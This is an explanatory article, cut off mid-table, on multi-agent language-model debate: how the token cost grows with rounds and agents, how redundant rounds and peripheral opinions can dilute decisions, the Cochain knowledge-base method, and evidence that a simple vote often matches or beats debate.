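# Too much discussion among AI agents: how redundant rounds and side opinions weaken decisions

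## How language-model agents discuss, decide and spend tokens

In a multi-agent language-model system, several AI language models work on one task, reading and replying to each other's messages until the group settles on an answer. Developers hope that one model will catch another's mistake or supply a fact that the others lack. But the exchange adds expense and delay, and past some point more discussion stops improving the answer. *Cochain* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition excessive collaboration. It uses the term insufficient collaboration for the opposite failure, in which a decision misses facts or constraints that other members could have supplied.

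Each member of such a group is an agent, a language model that produces messages or actions. It has a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a search engine. The definition in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) also includes planning and a memory that lasts from one call of the model to the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a single model that plans, uses tools and criticises its own drafts as one agent, because all of its reasoning runs in one loop. The agents in a team are often copies of the same model, but their answers differ, partly because a model picks its words with some randomness and partly because developers may give each copy its own persona, such as a lawyer or a physician.

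### Tokens and the context window

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a 300-token message is roughly 225 words. Providers charge by the token, and the tokens a model generates can include hidden reasoning as well as its answer.

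A model keeps no record of its earlier calls, so the surrounding software has to resend everything an agent needs for its next turn, including the question. This resending accounts for most of the expense of long discussions.

The context window is the most text that a model can take in at one call. A discussion that outgrows it must be shortened. Kim and colleagues' software truncates the history, while other systems summarise it. Summarising takes extra computation and loses information, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*.

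### Who reads whom

A discussion is any exchange of messages before a decision. Debate is a stricter protocol, first used with language models in 2023, in which the agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over a set number of rounds. A round is one cycle in which the agents read earlier messages and each reply. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, count rounds this way, so a vote on the first, separate answers is a debate of zero rounds. Other researchers count the first answers as round one, so comparing their formulas with those in *Debate or Vote* requires shifting the round number by one.

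In the simplest layout, every agent reads every other agent. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) counts this as n(n − 1) messages a round for n agents, which is twenty messages for five agents and ninety for ten. A sparse layout limits how many neighbours each agent reads. If five agents form a ring and each reads the two beside it, ten messages pass in a round, but a fact that one agent holds takes two rounds to reach the agents farthest from it.

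The other common way to reduce message traffic is to use a central agent, which collects the members' answers, combines them and sends back a result. In *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), this agent is an instructor that also picks who speaks and in what order. The members read much less, but the whole group depends on how well one agent selects. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists two other structures, layered teams and a pool of messages that all agents share.

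A diagram of the links between agents may not show everything each agent can see. If the agents share an environment, such as a folder of files, a layout with few links may still show everything to everyone. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) makes this point about the star layout, which has one agent at the center. The links also don't show how much history each message carries. Wang and colleagues distinguish agents that read the full log of the last round, agents that add their own running summary of everything earlier, and agents that read only the instructor's summary. Agents may also all write at once or take turns, in which case later speakers see what earlier ones have just written.

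### How the group decides

A majority vote picks the most frequent answer, even if it has no more than half the votes. If five agents answer A, A, B, C and D, then A wins with two votes. Kaesberg and colleagues describe three other voting methods, in which agents rank the candidate answers, approve as many as they like, or divide up to 25 points among them. In their set-up, a tie leads to another round of discussion.

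Under consensus, the agents must converge on one shared answer. The same researchers required agreement from more than half, more than 66 percent or all of the agents, so the five answers above would miss every threshold and the discussion would continue. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate in legal reasoning, says that voting keeps the agents' lines of reasoning separate until the final step, while consensus makes them negotiate along the way. Many systems combine the two. The leaderless groups of Wang and colleagues stop as soon as they agree, and take a majority vote if they reach a maximum number of rounds.

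The last option is a judge, a model that decides for the group. It may be a separate agent that reads the discussion at the end, or the instructor, which then also decides when the discussion ends. A judge is convenient when the answers are long texts, because no two agents will write the same text and counting identical answers won't work. Even then, a program can replace the judge by choosing the text most similar to all the others.

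The decision rule affects how long agents talk. Agents that vote can do so at any time, even before reading anything, while agents that need consensus keep talking until they agree or reach a limit, whether or not the extra rounds add anything new.

### What the rounds cost

Suppose five agents discuss a 100-token question in messages of 300 tokens each. Each agent first reads the question and writes an answer, which takes 500 tokens of input and 1,500 of output in total. The group could vote at this point, having used 2,000 tokens.

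Suppose that it debates for five rounds instead, and that each agent reads the question plus the five messages of the previous round, its own among them. One agent reads 100 + 1,500 = 1,600 tokens. The group reads 8,000 a round, and over five rounds

5 × 5 × (100 + 1,500) = 40,000 input tokens.

For K agents, T rounds, a question of Q tokens and messages of L tokens, the total is T × K × (Q + K × L) tokens, following the accounting in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026). This formula assumes that all messages are the same length and leaves out the first answers. Each round adds the same amount, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

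If each agent reads the whole transcript so far, it reads five messages in the first debate round, ten in the second and twenty-five in the fifth.

| Debate round | Messages in the transcript | Input tokens if agents read only the previous round | Input tokens if agents read the whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 8,000 | 15,500 |
| 3 | 15 | 8,000 | 23,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 8,000 | 30,500 |
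| 5 | 25 | 8,000 | 38,000 |
| Total | | 40,000 | 115,000 |

Each round now uses 7,500 more tokens than the one before. Reading the transcript takes K² × L × (1 + 2 + … + T) tokens in total. The sum in brackets equals T(T + 1)/2, which is close to half the square of T for long debates. Reading the question adds T × K × Q tokens. Wu and colleagues write the transcript total as K²LR(R − 1)/2. They count the first answers as a round, so R is 6 here and their formula gives 112,500 tokens. The question, which they leave out, adds the other 2,500.

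Doubling the debate from five rounds to ten doubles the input tokens for the group that reads only the previous round, from 40,000 to 80,000. For the group that reads everything, input tokens rise from 115,000 to 417,500, about 3.6 times as many. In longer debates, doubling the number of rounds brings this increase closer to fourfold.

Adding agents sharply increases token use under both rules, because each new agent reads everyone else's messages and writes one that everyone reads. Ten agents that read only the previous round use 155,000 input tokens in five rounds, nearly four times as many as five agents. Layouts that limit what agents read reduce this total. Five agents in a ring, each reading its own last message and two others, use 25,000 input tokens in five rounds. With a sixth, central agent that reads the five messages and returns one 300-token summary, the total is 18,000. Five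 agents write only 9,000 tokens across their first answers and five debate rounds, regardless of how much they read.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) logs tokens, money and delay separately, which is useful because the three can grow at different rates. Providers often charge less for input they have stored from an earlier call, and each call repeats the earlier transcript, so the bill can rise more slowly than the token count. Agents within a round can run at the same time, so adding agents may barely lengthen the wait. Adding rounds does lengthen it, because no agent can start the next round until the slowest message it needs has arrived.

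### Redundant rounds and peripheral opinions

*Cut the Crap* (2024) calls a link between agents redundant if removing it keeps performance within a set tolerance. *AgentDropout* (2025) states a simpler condition, that the trimmed network does at least as well as the full one. By the same test, a round of discussion is redundant if removing it would leave the decision no worse.

By this definition, whether a round is redundant depends on how it affects the decision, not on how its messages read. A round full of new arguments is redundant if the group would have decided equally well without it, and even a repetitive round may be necessary if the repetition persuades an agent to abandon a wrong answer. Because removing a round from the middle of a debate changes everything after it, the practical test is to stop the debate earlier and compare the decisions.

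A peripheral opinion is one that has little to do with the decision or comes from an agent with little relevant knowledge. Suppose five agents must decide whether a bridge can carry heavier trucks. A remark that the railings need paint is peripheral, even if true. A load estimate from an agent that has seen only the budget is also peripheral, even though it is on topic.

Such contributions can weaken a decision through dilution even if they are not false. The decisive information loses weight or attention as other contributions accumulate. In a vote, the one agent that has done the structural calculation has one vote of five. Its first message makes up 300 of the 1,600 tokens that each agent reads in the first debate round, or 19 percent. If the agents read the whole transcript, that message is 4 percent of what they read by the fifth round. A message's share of the text is only a rough guide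 to its influence on a model, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. If the agents read only the previous round, the text doesn't accumulate, but they no longer see the calculation after one round unless some agent repeats it.

### Three harms and the evidence for each

People who complain of too much discussion may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one will not do for another.

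The mildest complaint is that extra rounds waste tokens when the group gives the answer it would have given anyway. To show this, a researcher needs the decision the group would have made after each round and the number of tokens used up to then. The starting point is a vote over the agents' first answers, which, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, requires no new calls to the model. The decisions have to be compared question by question, because the total score can stay the same while the answers change. A group that scores 70 out of 100 both before and after a debate may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others.

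A more serious complaint is that discussion replaces a good answer with a worse one. Here the researcher needs questions with known answers, or at least a trustworthy way to score quality, and a count of changes in both directions. Say that agents start with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. One round of debate corrects 20 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of the right ones. Debate looks twice as good at repairing as at damaging, yet it gains 60 answers and loses 70. In general, if p is the share of right answers before the round, the change is

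(1 − p) × (rate of wrong to right) − p × (rate of right to wrong).

With these two rates, any group that starts more than two-thirds correct becomes less accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula describes the average agent, not the group's vote, and keeps the rates fixed however many of an agent's peers are right, so real groups may not follow it exactly.

Models often change their answers when asked the same question again, so counting changes isn't enough to blame the discussion. A fair test includes a control run in which the agents take the same number of turns but either don't see one another's messages or see messages about a different question. Only the changes beyond those in the control run can count against the discussion. A fair test also compares the debate with a vote among the same agents at the start, because a debate can beat a single agent and still do worse than that vote.

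The remaining complaint is that the group stops answering the question. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "problem drift" for a systematic decline in performance over successive turns as agents diverge from the original task. Its main measure subtracts the previous round's score from the current one, so a negative number means that the answer got worse. That number alone can't distinguish a wrong answer to the original question from an answer to a different one. A person or a judge model has to check whether the final answer addresses the original question, regardless of whether it is correct. For example, if the question is whether a bridge can carry certain trucks, a mistaken "no" addresses it, but a sound schedule for repainting the railings does not. Multiple-choice tests tend to hide this failure because the agents have to choose a listed option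 whatever they have been discussing, so evidence of drift has to come from the transcript.

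## A car-manufacturing workflow: discussion replaced by a prepared knowledge base

In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues first posted their work on Cochain, which is designed to give an agent the knowledge of other agents without a discussion between them. They built it for what they call business workflows, processes with many specialised stages in which a decision at one stage has to respect the constraints of the others. Their main case is car manufacturing, which they divide into design, production, supply chain and quality control.

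They call collaboration insufficient when a system makes a decision without considering the constraints of later stages, so that the answer looks reasonable to one department but can't work for the company as a whole. They call it excessive when many agents take part directly and simultaneously in every decision. This adds cost and draws attention away from the main issue, and it can lead the group to choose an answer everyone accepts over an accurate one. Excess here depends more on how many agents take part than on how many rounds they talk.

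One of the study's examples is replacing steel with carbon fibre. An agent with only design knowledge might recommend the change because carbon fibre is lighter, without checking whether the factory can form and join the new parts or whether suppliers can deliver enough of the material. Specialists from every stage will raise those questions, along with many others. Zhao and colleagues illustrate excess with a diagram in which a discussion of a car-making problem drifts into inventory rollout and price volatility. But the price of carbon fibre could determine whether the swap makes sense. It can be hard to tell a missing constraint from a peripheral opinion until someone has worked on the problem.

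### How Cochain prepares its material

The collaboration in Cochain happens before any user asks a question. Its developers build two records, a knowledge graph and a "prompts tree", and a single model then consults them for each question. Both are shared artifacts, prepared records that agents consult instead of messaging one another. (Other systems use specifications or summaries for the same purpose.)

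A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two things and the relation between them. One triple in the study links injuries to traffic accidents by the relation "is a result of". The first batch of triples comes from the training data, which has a set of question-and-answer pairs for every stage. Software extracts the facts in each pair.

Much of what a specialist knows never appears in such answers. A production engineer may take it for granted that a certain press can't handle a certain material, for example. To get at this tacit knowledge, Cochain puts counterfactual questions to specialist agents:

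1. Software changes one important condition in a training question while keeping its purpose. It has templates for several kinds of change, including substitutions, extreme conditions and reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. Swapping steel for carbon fibre would be a substitution.
2. The specialist agent for that stage answers the altered question. If the underlying model has open weights, the specialist is a copy that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on data from the stage.
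3. A general-purpose model labels the answer reasonable, ambiguous or unreasonable and suggests improvements. The specialist revises until it gets the label "reasonable".
4. Software extracts new triples from the altered question and its final answer, with an emphasis on causal phrases such as "depends on" and "relies on".

Zhao and colleagues justify this with a formula for the probability of an answer to an altered question:

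P(answer | question) = ∫ P(answer | h, question) × P(h | θ) × P(θ | question) dθ

Here θ stands for the considerations the specialist doesn't state, and h for the internal state those considerations produce. Each possible set of unstated considerations makes some answers more likely than others, and the formula sums over all the sets. But no step of the procedure estimates these probabilities. The formula expresses the hope that unstated considerations will show up in the answers, but the graph can contain only what the specialist wrote.

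The facts seem sound. Two domain experts rated 2,000 triples, half of them from the counterfactual questions, and gave average scores of 4.99 out of 5 for correctness and 4.31 for depth.

When a user asks something, software picks out the keywords and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for entries in the graph and compares the two by cosine similarity,

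similarity = (k · n) / (‖k‖ × ‖n‖),

where k is the embedding of the keyword and n that of the entry. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Cochain keeps the entries above a set threshold and joins facts from different stages into causal chains wherever they share an entity. If the design data link a lighter body to carbon fibre, and the production data link carbon fibre to a particular moulding process, then "carbon fibre" is the bridge between them.

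The developers distil short pieces of guidance from the answers of specialist agents and arrange them by stage in the prompts tree. A path through the tree gives one piece of guidance for each stage. For a question about cutting costs, one path recommends faster prototyping in design and lightweight materials in the supply chain. For production, the guidance is to analyse how those materials perform and what they cost, and for quality control, it is to check that they meet the requirements.

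Software puts the question, the retrieved facts, the causal chain and the path from the tree into a fixed template, and one model writes the answer. On the automotive data, this raises the average input from 93 tokens to 502. Searching the graph takes about 0.6 seconds, searching the tree takes almost no time, and writing the answer takes 39 seconds.

A prepared knowledge base can fail if the search misses something. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 50 questions by blocking the keywords for each question's target problem, and the main quality score fell only from 74.16 to 73.87. They credit the links in the graph, which can lead back to a concept that the keyword search missed. The test doesn't cover knowledge that is missing from the graph. If no specialist mentioned that a supplier was unreliable, the answering agent has no one to ask about it, so collaboration is again insufficient.

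### Scores against four discussion methods

Zhao and colleagues compared Cochain with four ways of holding a discussion:

- In PMC, a manager splits the question into subtasks, specialists work on them, and another agent combines the results.
- In MedAgents, specialists write analyses, an assistant merges them into a report, and the specialists vote on whether they agree with it. A manager then writes the answer.
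- Debate comes in two versions, which the researchers call "short" and "long".
- In Chain of Agents, each specialist adds to a summary and passes it on, and a manager writes the answer from the last version.

*Chain of Agents* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) introduced that last method for texts too long for one model, with each agent reading a different chunk. Zhao and colleagues ran it without any source documents, the material it was designed to handle.

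The questions come from *MSCoRe* (Lei, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 126,696 questions with reference answers, built for several industries. The two research teams overlap. Easy questions concern one stage of production, such as choosing a light material for a part, while hard ones require a plan that covers most of the production chain.

The main score is BERTScore, which matches each token of an answer with the most similar token of the reference answer, and the other way round, and combines the two results. An identical text would score 100. These are the scores for Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model:

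| Method | Automotive | Pharmaceutical | E-commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC | 65.86 | 66.97 | 71.02 |
| MedAgents | 65.16 | 65.84 | 69.45 |
| Debate, "short" | 65.30 | 70.62 | 73.03 |
| Debate, "long" | 65.61 | 60.57 | 72.41 |
| Chain of Agents | 70.70 | 76.98 | 79.24 |
| Cochain | 75.05 | 78.50 | 80.22 |

A single fine-tuned Qwen2-7B agent without Cochain scored 71.72 on one stage of the automotive workflow, higher than all four discussion methods. The comparison is approximate because the single agent's score covers only that stage, but Cochain's score there (75.39) was almost the same as its score in the table.

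The researchers repeated the comparison with three other models (Pangu-1B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Cochain had the highest BERTScore for every model in every industry, leading the best discussion method by 0.7 to 4.5 points. Current models are far stronger than all four models tested, and might benefit more from discussion or need less help from a prepared record.

To find out which parts of Cochain matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. With Qwen2-7B, the BERTScores were as follows:

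| Version | Automotive | Pharmaceutical | E-commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.39 | 78.48 | 79.91 |
| Without the knowledge graph | 75.21 | 76.34 | 76.72 |
| Without causal chains | 75.20 | 76.20 | 76.86 |
| Without the prompts tree | 73.08 | 76.19 | 76.59 |

On the automotive data, the knowledge graph added only 0.2 points, while the tree added 2.3. Skipping any one stage of the tree also lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the tree is the most important part holds for this data, but with DeepSeek-R1-7B on the e-commerce data, removing the graph lowered the score by 5.3 points and removing the tree lowered it by 3.7.

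Experts from a large carmaker also compared answers from Qwen2-7B using Cochain with answers from GPT-4, a much larger model. They judged Cochain's answer better in 40% of comparisons, worse in 9% and similar in 51%. (An earlier version of the paper reported wins in about 60%.) These expert judgments are better evidence of quality than similarity to a reference text. But GPT-4 worked alone, without a prepared record or training on car manufacturing, so the comparison supports specialised preparation and does not test the effect of discussion.

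The same goes for a test in which GPT-4 rated complete solutions assembled from the answers of four stages. It gave them 6.3 out of 10 without Cochain and 9.2 with it. The weaker solutions came from agents that had worked separately, so the improvement is evidence that those agents collaborated too little and that Cochain can make up for it.

### When the preparation pays for itself

Zhao and colleagues report that Cochain uses 1.98 million tokens, including setup, for 1,000 queries on the pharmaceutical data, compared with 8.08 million for long debate. They also report that Cochain reads 534 tokens and writes 830 for a single query. At that rate, 1,000 queries take 1.36 million tokens, so the remaining 0.62 million must be setup.

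A long debate uses 8,080 tokens per query, which is 6,716 more than Cochain. The setup therefore pays for itself after

620,000 / 6,716 ≈ 92 queries.

The break-even point of 92 queries counts only the prompts tree as setup, according to the caption to the published figure. It leaves out fine-tuning the specialists and building the knowledge graph, with its altered questions, answers, evaluations and revisions. An earlier version of the paper lists about 14,500 pharmaceutical question-and-answer pairs, averaging roughly 1,600 tokens each. Having a model read each pair just once would take 23.6 million tokens and raise the break-even point to about 3,600 queries. The true figure would be higher, since the specialists also have to write answers and the evaluator has to read them.

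A company that answers similar questions every day would soon use the knowledge base enough to justify preparing it, but for a one-off decision the preparation would be a waste. If the graph adds as little as it does on the automotive data, building only the tree might be sensible.

Long debate is also a weak baseline because, at least on the automotive data, a single agent did better than any of the discussions. A company would more naturally compare Cochain with a single agent. On the pharmaceutical data, a single agent uses 1,169 tokens per query, 195 fewer than Cochain, so Cochain never makes up for the tokens used to set it up.

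| Tokens for pharmaceutical queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.12 million | 1.17 million | 11.7 million |
| Cochain, with the tree as setup | 0.76 million | 1.98 million | 14.3 million |
| Long debate | 0.81 million | 8.08 million | 80.8 million |

Cochain still costs less money than a single agent, at 0.37 cents per query compared with 0.44, because its answers are shorter and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens at the prices behind the study's figures. With that saving, Cochain would recover the cost of the tree after several hundred to a few thousand queries, depending on what share of the setup tokens were output. The saving over long debate, which costs 2 cents per query, is much larger. Cochain is also faster than both, at 45 seconds per query, compared with 61 for a single agent and 575 for a long debate.

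So the main reason to choose Cochain over a single agent is that it gives better answers. On the automotive data, these forms of discussion cost several times as much as a single agent and scored lower.

### Is too much collaboration worse than too little?

Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that excessive collaboration does substantially worse than insufficient collaboration. They treat the single agent as insufficient collaboration and the discussion methods as excessive. To estimate the harm from insufficient collaboration, they gave the single agent five hand-written prompts with constraints from other stages, which raised its score from 71.72 to 72.54. By these numbers, missing constraints lowered the score by about 0.8 points, while discussion lowered it by between 1 and 6.6.

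The evidence for this ranking is weak, partly because the estimate of 0.8 points depends on which five prompts the researchers wrote. Cochain also works by supplying constraints from other stages, and it raised the same agent's score by 3.7 points. By that measure, insufficiency does more harm than Chain of Agents but less than debate.

A larger problem is that BERTScore gives higher scores to answers written in the style of the reference. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B raised its score from 62.25 to 70.68 without any collaboration, a bigger change than the gap between the single agent and the worst discussion method. Pangu-1B outscored Claude 3.5 Haiku under every method in every industry. This is probably because it had learned to write like the benchmark, since it seems unlikely that a model with a billion parameters gives better advice on drug development than Claude does.

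The discussion methods also end with instructions that steer the output away from that style. In MedAgents, for instance, the final agent is a senior manager who has to balance innovation, feasibility, cost and quality. Its answer may score badly because it reads like a management plan, even if the discussion did no harm.

The reference answers also have problems. Lei and colleagues had a language model write them, with instructions to give a coordinated analysis across several stages. Another model discarded weak question-answer pairs, judging them partly by how many stages they covered. Ten industry experts judged 87 of 100 generated samples and 83 of 100 human-written samples to be human work, so they seem to have answered "human" most of the time. Nobody asked them whether the advice was right. Lei and colleagues also warn that wordy models can overlap more with the reference answers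 on hard questions without reasoning any better.

One published example shows how this can go wrong. The question is how to bring user-experience design into the development of a car's infotainment system. The reference answer begins with user research and interface design, then turns to lightweight materials, better use of those materials and the strength of the optimised structure. These have little to do with how a driver uses a touchscreen. From a team member, they would count as peripheral opinions, but here an answer scores higher for including them. Nearly the same phrases occur in the prompts tree's path for cutting car-making costs, which suggests that the tree and the reference answers share a source. If so, a model that reads the tree has an advantage in matching the reference.

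PMC's answer to the same question does stray from the topic, proposing to spend 5 to 8 million dollars on a digital platform and bringing in blockchain. The debate's answer stays with the interface and discusses gestures, eye tracking and augmented reality. Zhao and colleagues fault it for neglecting the wider workflow. By their own definitions that is insufficient collaboration, yet the answer's low score counts as evidence against excessive collaboration.

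The debate prompts help explain this. In the automotive template, every debater is a design expert who is instructed to keep the other stages in mind, but no agent represents production or the supply chain. The problems in these debates therefore can't have come from specialists in other departments crowding out the designers.

The templates for "short" and "long" debates differ in wording, but neither gives a number of rounds. The short prompt tells the expert to update its answer in light of the others. The long prompt adds an instruction to treat the other answers as additional suggestions and a reminder about the constraints of the whole production chain. Long debates used only 10 to 23 percent more tokens than short ones, depending on the industry, which fits a difference in wording better than extra rounds. Both kinds were brief. In a short debate on an automotive question, all the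 agents together wrote less than five times as much as a single agent writes in one answer.

The scores don't show a consistent effect either. Across four models and three industries, the short version did better in eight cases and the long version in four, and all but one of the differences were under two points. The exception was Qwen2-7B on the pharmaceutical data, which scored 70.62 with the short version and 60.57 with the long one. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 71.46 and 71.54 on the same data. If longer discussion caused the drop, it should have lowered both models' scores, so Qwen2-7B, a small model, may just have handled the longer prompt poorly.

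Comparing the discussion methods with one another doesn't show that longer discussion lowers scores. With Claude 3.5 Haiku on the automotive data, PMC used about 18,300 tokens per query, two and a half times as many as MedAgents (about 7,400), but their scores were almost the same (64.06 for PMC and 64.38 for MedAgents). The methods differ in many ways besides length, so this comparison can't rule out an effect.

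The best evidence for the claim comes from a smaller experiment. Zhao and colleagues gave Cochain's prepared material to the discussion methods, which raised PMC's score from 66.51 to 69.13 and MedAgents' from 66.23 to 67.45 on the pharmaceutical data with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Cochain alone, with one agent and no discussion, scored 72.83. Since all three had the prepared material, discussion seems to have lowered scores by 4 to 5 points. However, the final instructions differed, and some of the gap may come from style.

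A benchmark that checks whether a job got done would avoid the trouble with style. *Auto-SLURP* (Shen and Shen, 2025) tested teams of agents as personal assistants, with commands such as sending an email or playing a song. Simulated servers carried out the requests, and a team succeeded only if the whole command worked. Teams run on four software frameworks, all using GPT-4, completed between 21 and 46 percent of 100 test commands.

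Shen and Shen also traced the failures to particular agents. In three of the four frameworks, the agent that interprets the command was responsible most often. Fine-tuning a small model for that role raised one team's success rate from 40 to 62 percent. In these teams a manager assigns the work and the agents don't debate, so the results can't show whether discussion does harm. But they do show that a team can fail because one agent does its job badly, regardless of how much the others say.

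The Cochain study never adds side opinions while keeping the agents and their instructions the same. Its closest experiment tests how much prepared material Cochain should retrieve. When the number of entries from the knowledge graph was fixed, scores rose and then fell as more prompts were retrieved from the tree, whatever the fixed number was. Varying the graph entries while keeping the number of prompts fixed produced no consistent pattern.

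The inverted U supports the idea of dilution, since additional guidance eventually made the answers worse. But this happened with only one agent and no discussion. Replacing a conversation with a prepared record doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide how much of the record the agent should read.

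## Five agents debating for up to five rounds, compared with a single vote

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced debate between language models in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Debate with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked better than a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies, as Ferreira, Liu and Zheng recount in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026). Du's debates of more than four rounds did about as well as those of four, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

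Choi and colleagues had five agents vote without reading anything from one another, and compared that vote with the vote after two, three and five rounds of debate. This separates the effect of discussion from the effect of voting, which a comparison with a single agent can't do.

### How the debates scored

The agents answered questions from seven benchmarks: 100 arithmetic problems, 300 grade-school word problems, 272 questions in professional medicine, 126 in formal logic, 300 sentence completions, 300 commonsense questions, and 300 pairs of texts where they had to pick the more helpful or less harmful one. All five agents were copies of the same small open-weight model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B.

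Choi and colleagues tried three layouts: a fully connected one, in which everyone reads everyone, a ring, and a centralised one, in which the central agent wrote a new answer each round. These are the average accuracies over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Vote without debate | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| Fully connected, 2 rounds | 73.77 | 69.29 |
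| Fully connected, 3 rounds | 71.12 | 67.88 |
| Fully connected, 5 rounds | 70.50 | 67.61 |
| Ring, 2 rounds | 73.30 | 69.90 |
| Ring, 3 rounds | 72.18 | 67.91 |
| Ring, 5 rounds | 71.60 | 67.52 |
| Centralised, 2 rounds | 65.51 | 60.94 |
| Centralised, 3 rounds | 66.09 | 60.53 |
| Centralised, 5 rounds | 66.72 | 56.70 |

Voting without debate had the highest average score for both models. In the fully connected and ring layouts, average scores fell from two rounds to three and again from three to five. With Qwen, a single agent scored higher than the fully connected debates of three and five rounds and every centralised debate, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats a single agent.

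With Qwen, much of the vote's lead comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of fully connected debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averages 73.2%, two rounds of debate 73.4%, and five rounds 71.1%. With Llama, the vote still leads without arithmetic, by 2.5 points over two rounds and 4.9 points over five. A score on 300 questions has a standard error of about two points, so small differences on a single benchmark mean little.

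The gap between debate and voting was also small for stronger models. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on the word problems, where a single agent scored 75.7%, the vote 94.3%, and fully connected debate between 93.7% and 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, debates of one to three rounds scored at most 1.6 points above or below the vote. For these models, the rounds mostly wasted tokens and did little harm to accuracy.

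The results differ from earlier reports partly because of how software extracts the agents' answers. On the word problems, Choi and colleagues first used the extraction method from Du's study, which gave one Qwen agent 66.2%, the vote 67.0% and a two-round debate 75.3%. They then told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format that the software could reliably find. The scores rose to 87.1% for one agent, 94.0% for the vote and 88.7% for the debate. Debate had scored higher than the vote under the first method because the software missed correct answers.

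### Why discussion might leave belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a mathematical model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an agent has a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one, written (3, 2). Its belief in the right answer is 3/5, so it gives that answer with probability 0.6. (In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts and then draws an answer from them. The overall probability is the same.)

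When the agent reads the group's answers, it adds one to the matching count for each. Say that it reads five answers, its own among them. If four are right, its counts become (7, 3) and its belief rises to 0.7. If only one is right, they become (4, 6) and its belief falls to 0.4. Each of the five answers is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of them are, and

expected new belief = (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

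The same thing happens with any numbers. If an agent's counts add up to A, its belief is p, and it reads n answers that are each right with probability p, then the expected new belief is

(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. A single debate may move an agent towards or away from the right answer, but these shifts cancel out on average over many debates, however many rounds they last.

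Voting can still help, because one or two mistaken agents lose to the other three. If five agents answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the vote's accuracy. If each of N agents is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the vote is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five agents with p = 0.6, the bound is less than 10%, far below the actual 68%, but for a hundred agents it is 86%. A second bound, for questions with many options, shows that a large enough group will probably choose the right answer even if most agents miss it, as long as the right answer is more popular than any wrong one.

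The gain from voting depends on agents making their mistakes separately. If four agents copied the fifth, the vote would be right 60% of the time, like a single agent. Debate causes a milder form of this problem because after one round all five agents have read the same five answers, so an unlucky set of first answers misleads them all. In the example, if three of the first five answers are wrong, every agent's belief drops to 0.5. Averaged over all possible first answers, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate, 66.7% after one round and 66.2% after two. In this model, debate slightly weakens the vote and doesn't change the agents' average accuracy.

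### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a careful derivation counts the same as a lucky guess. People usually hold a debate in the hope that participants will recognise the better argument, but the model rules this out. The theorem therefore shows that debate doesn't improve the average agent if agents treat all answers alike, but not that debate is useless.

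In the model, agents also answer in proportion to their beliefs. If they instead adopted the most common of the five answers, each would be right 68% of the time, up from 60%. Debate would then improve the average agent, but the group would do no better than by voting at the start.

Finally, the theorem requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, because they see the same answers and update in the same way, but agents in other layouts may not. Choi and colleagues describe three agents in a line, each starting with counts of (1, 1), of whom only the first answers correctly. The first agent reads one right and one wrong answer, so its belief stays at 0.5. The middle agent reads all three answers and falls to 0.4, while the last reads two wrong answers and falls to 0.25. The average of the three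 beliefs is 0.383, so another round should pull the middle agent's belief down slightly.

The theorem can still hold for the group's pooled belief when agents differ, provided that they all read one another and each agent's counts add up to the same total. The model does not cover an agent that disagrees without saying so.

### Was accuracy really flat?

To check the theory, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five agents before any vote, and they describe it as essentially flat over the rounds. Here are the figures for Qwen in the fully connected layout, in percent, with the score of a single agent that had read no other answers:

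| Benchmark | One agent | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| Word problems | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
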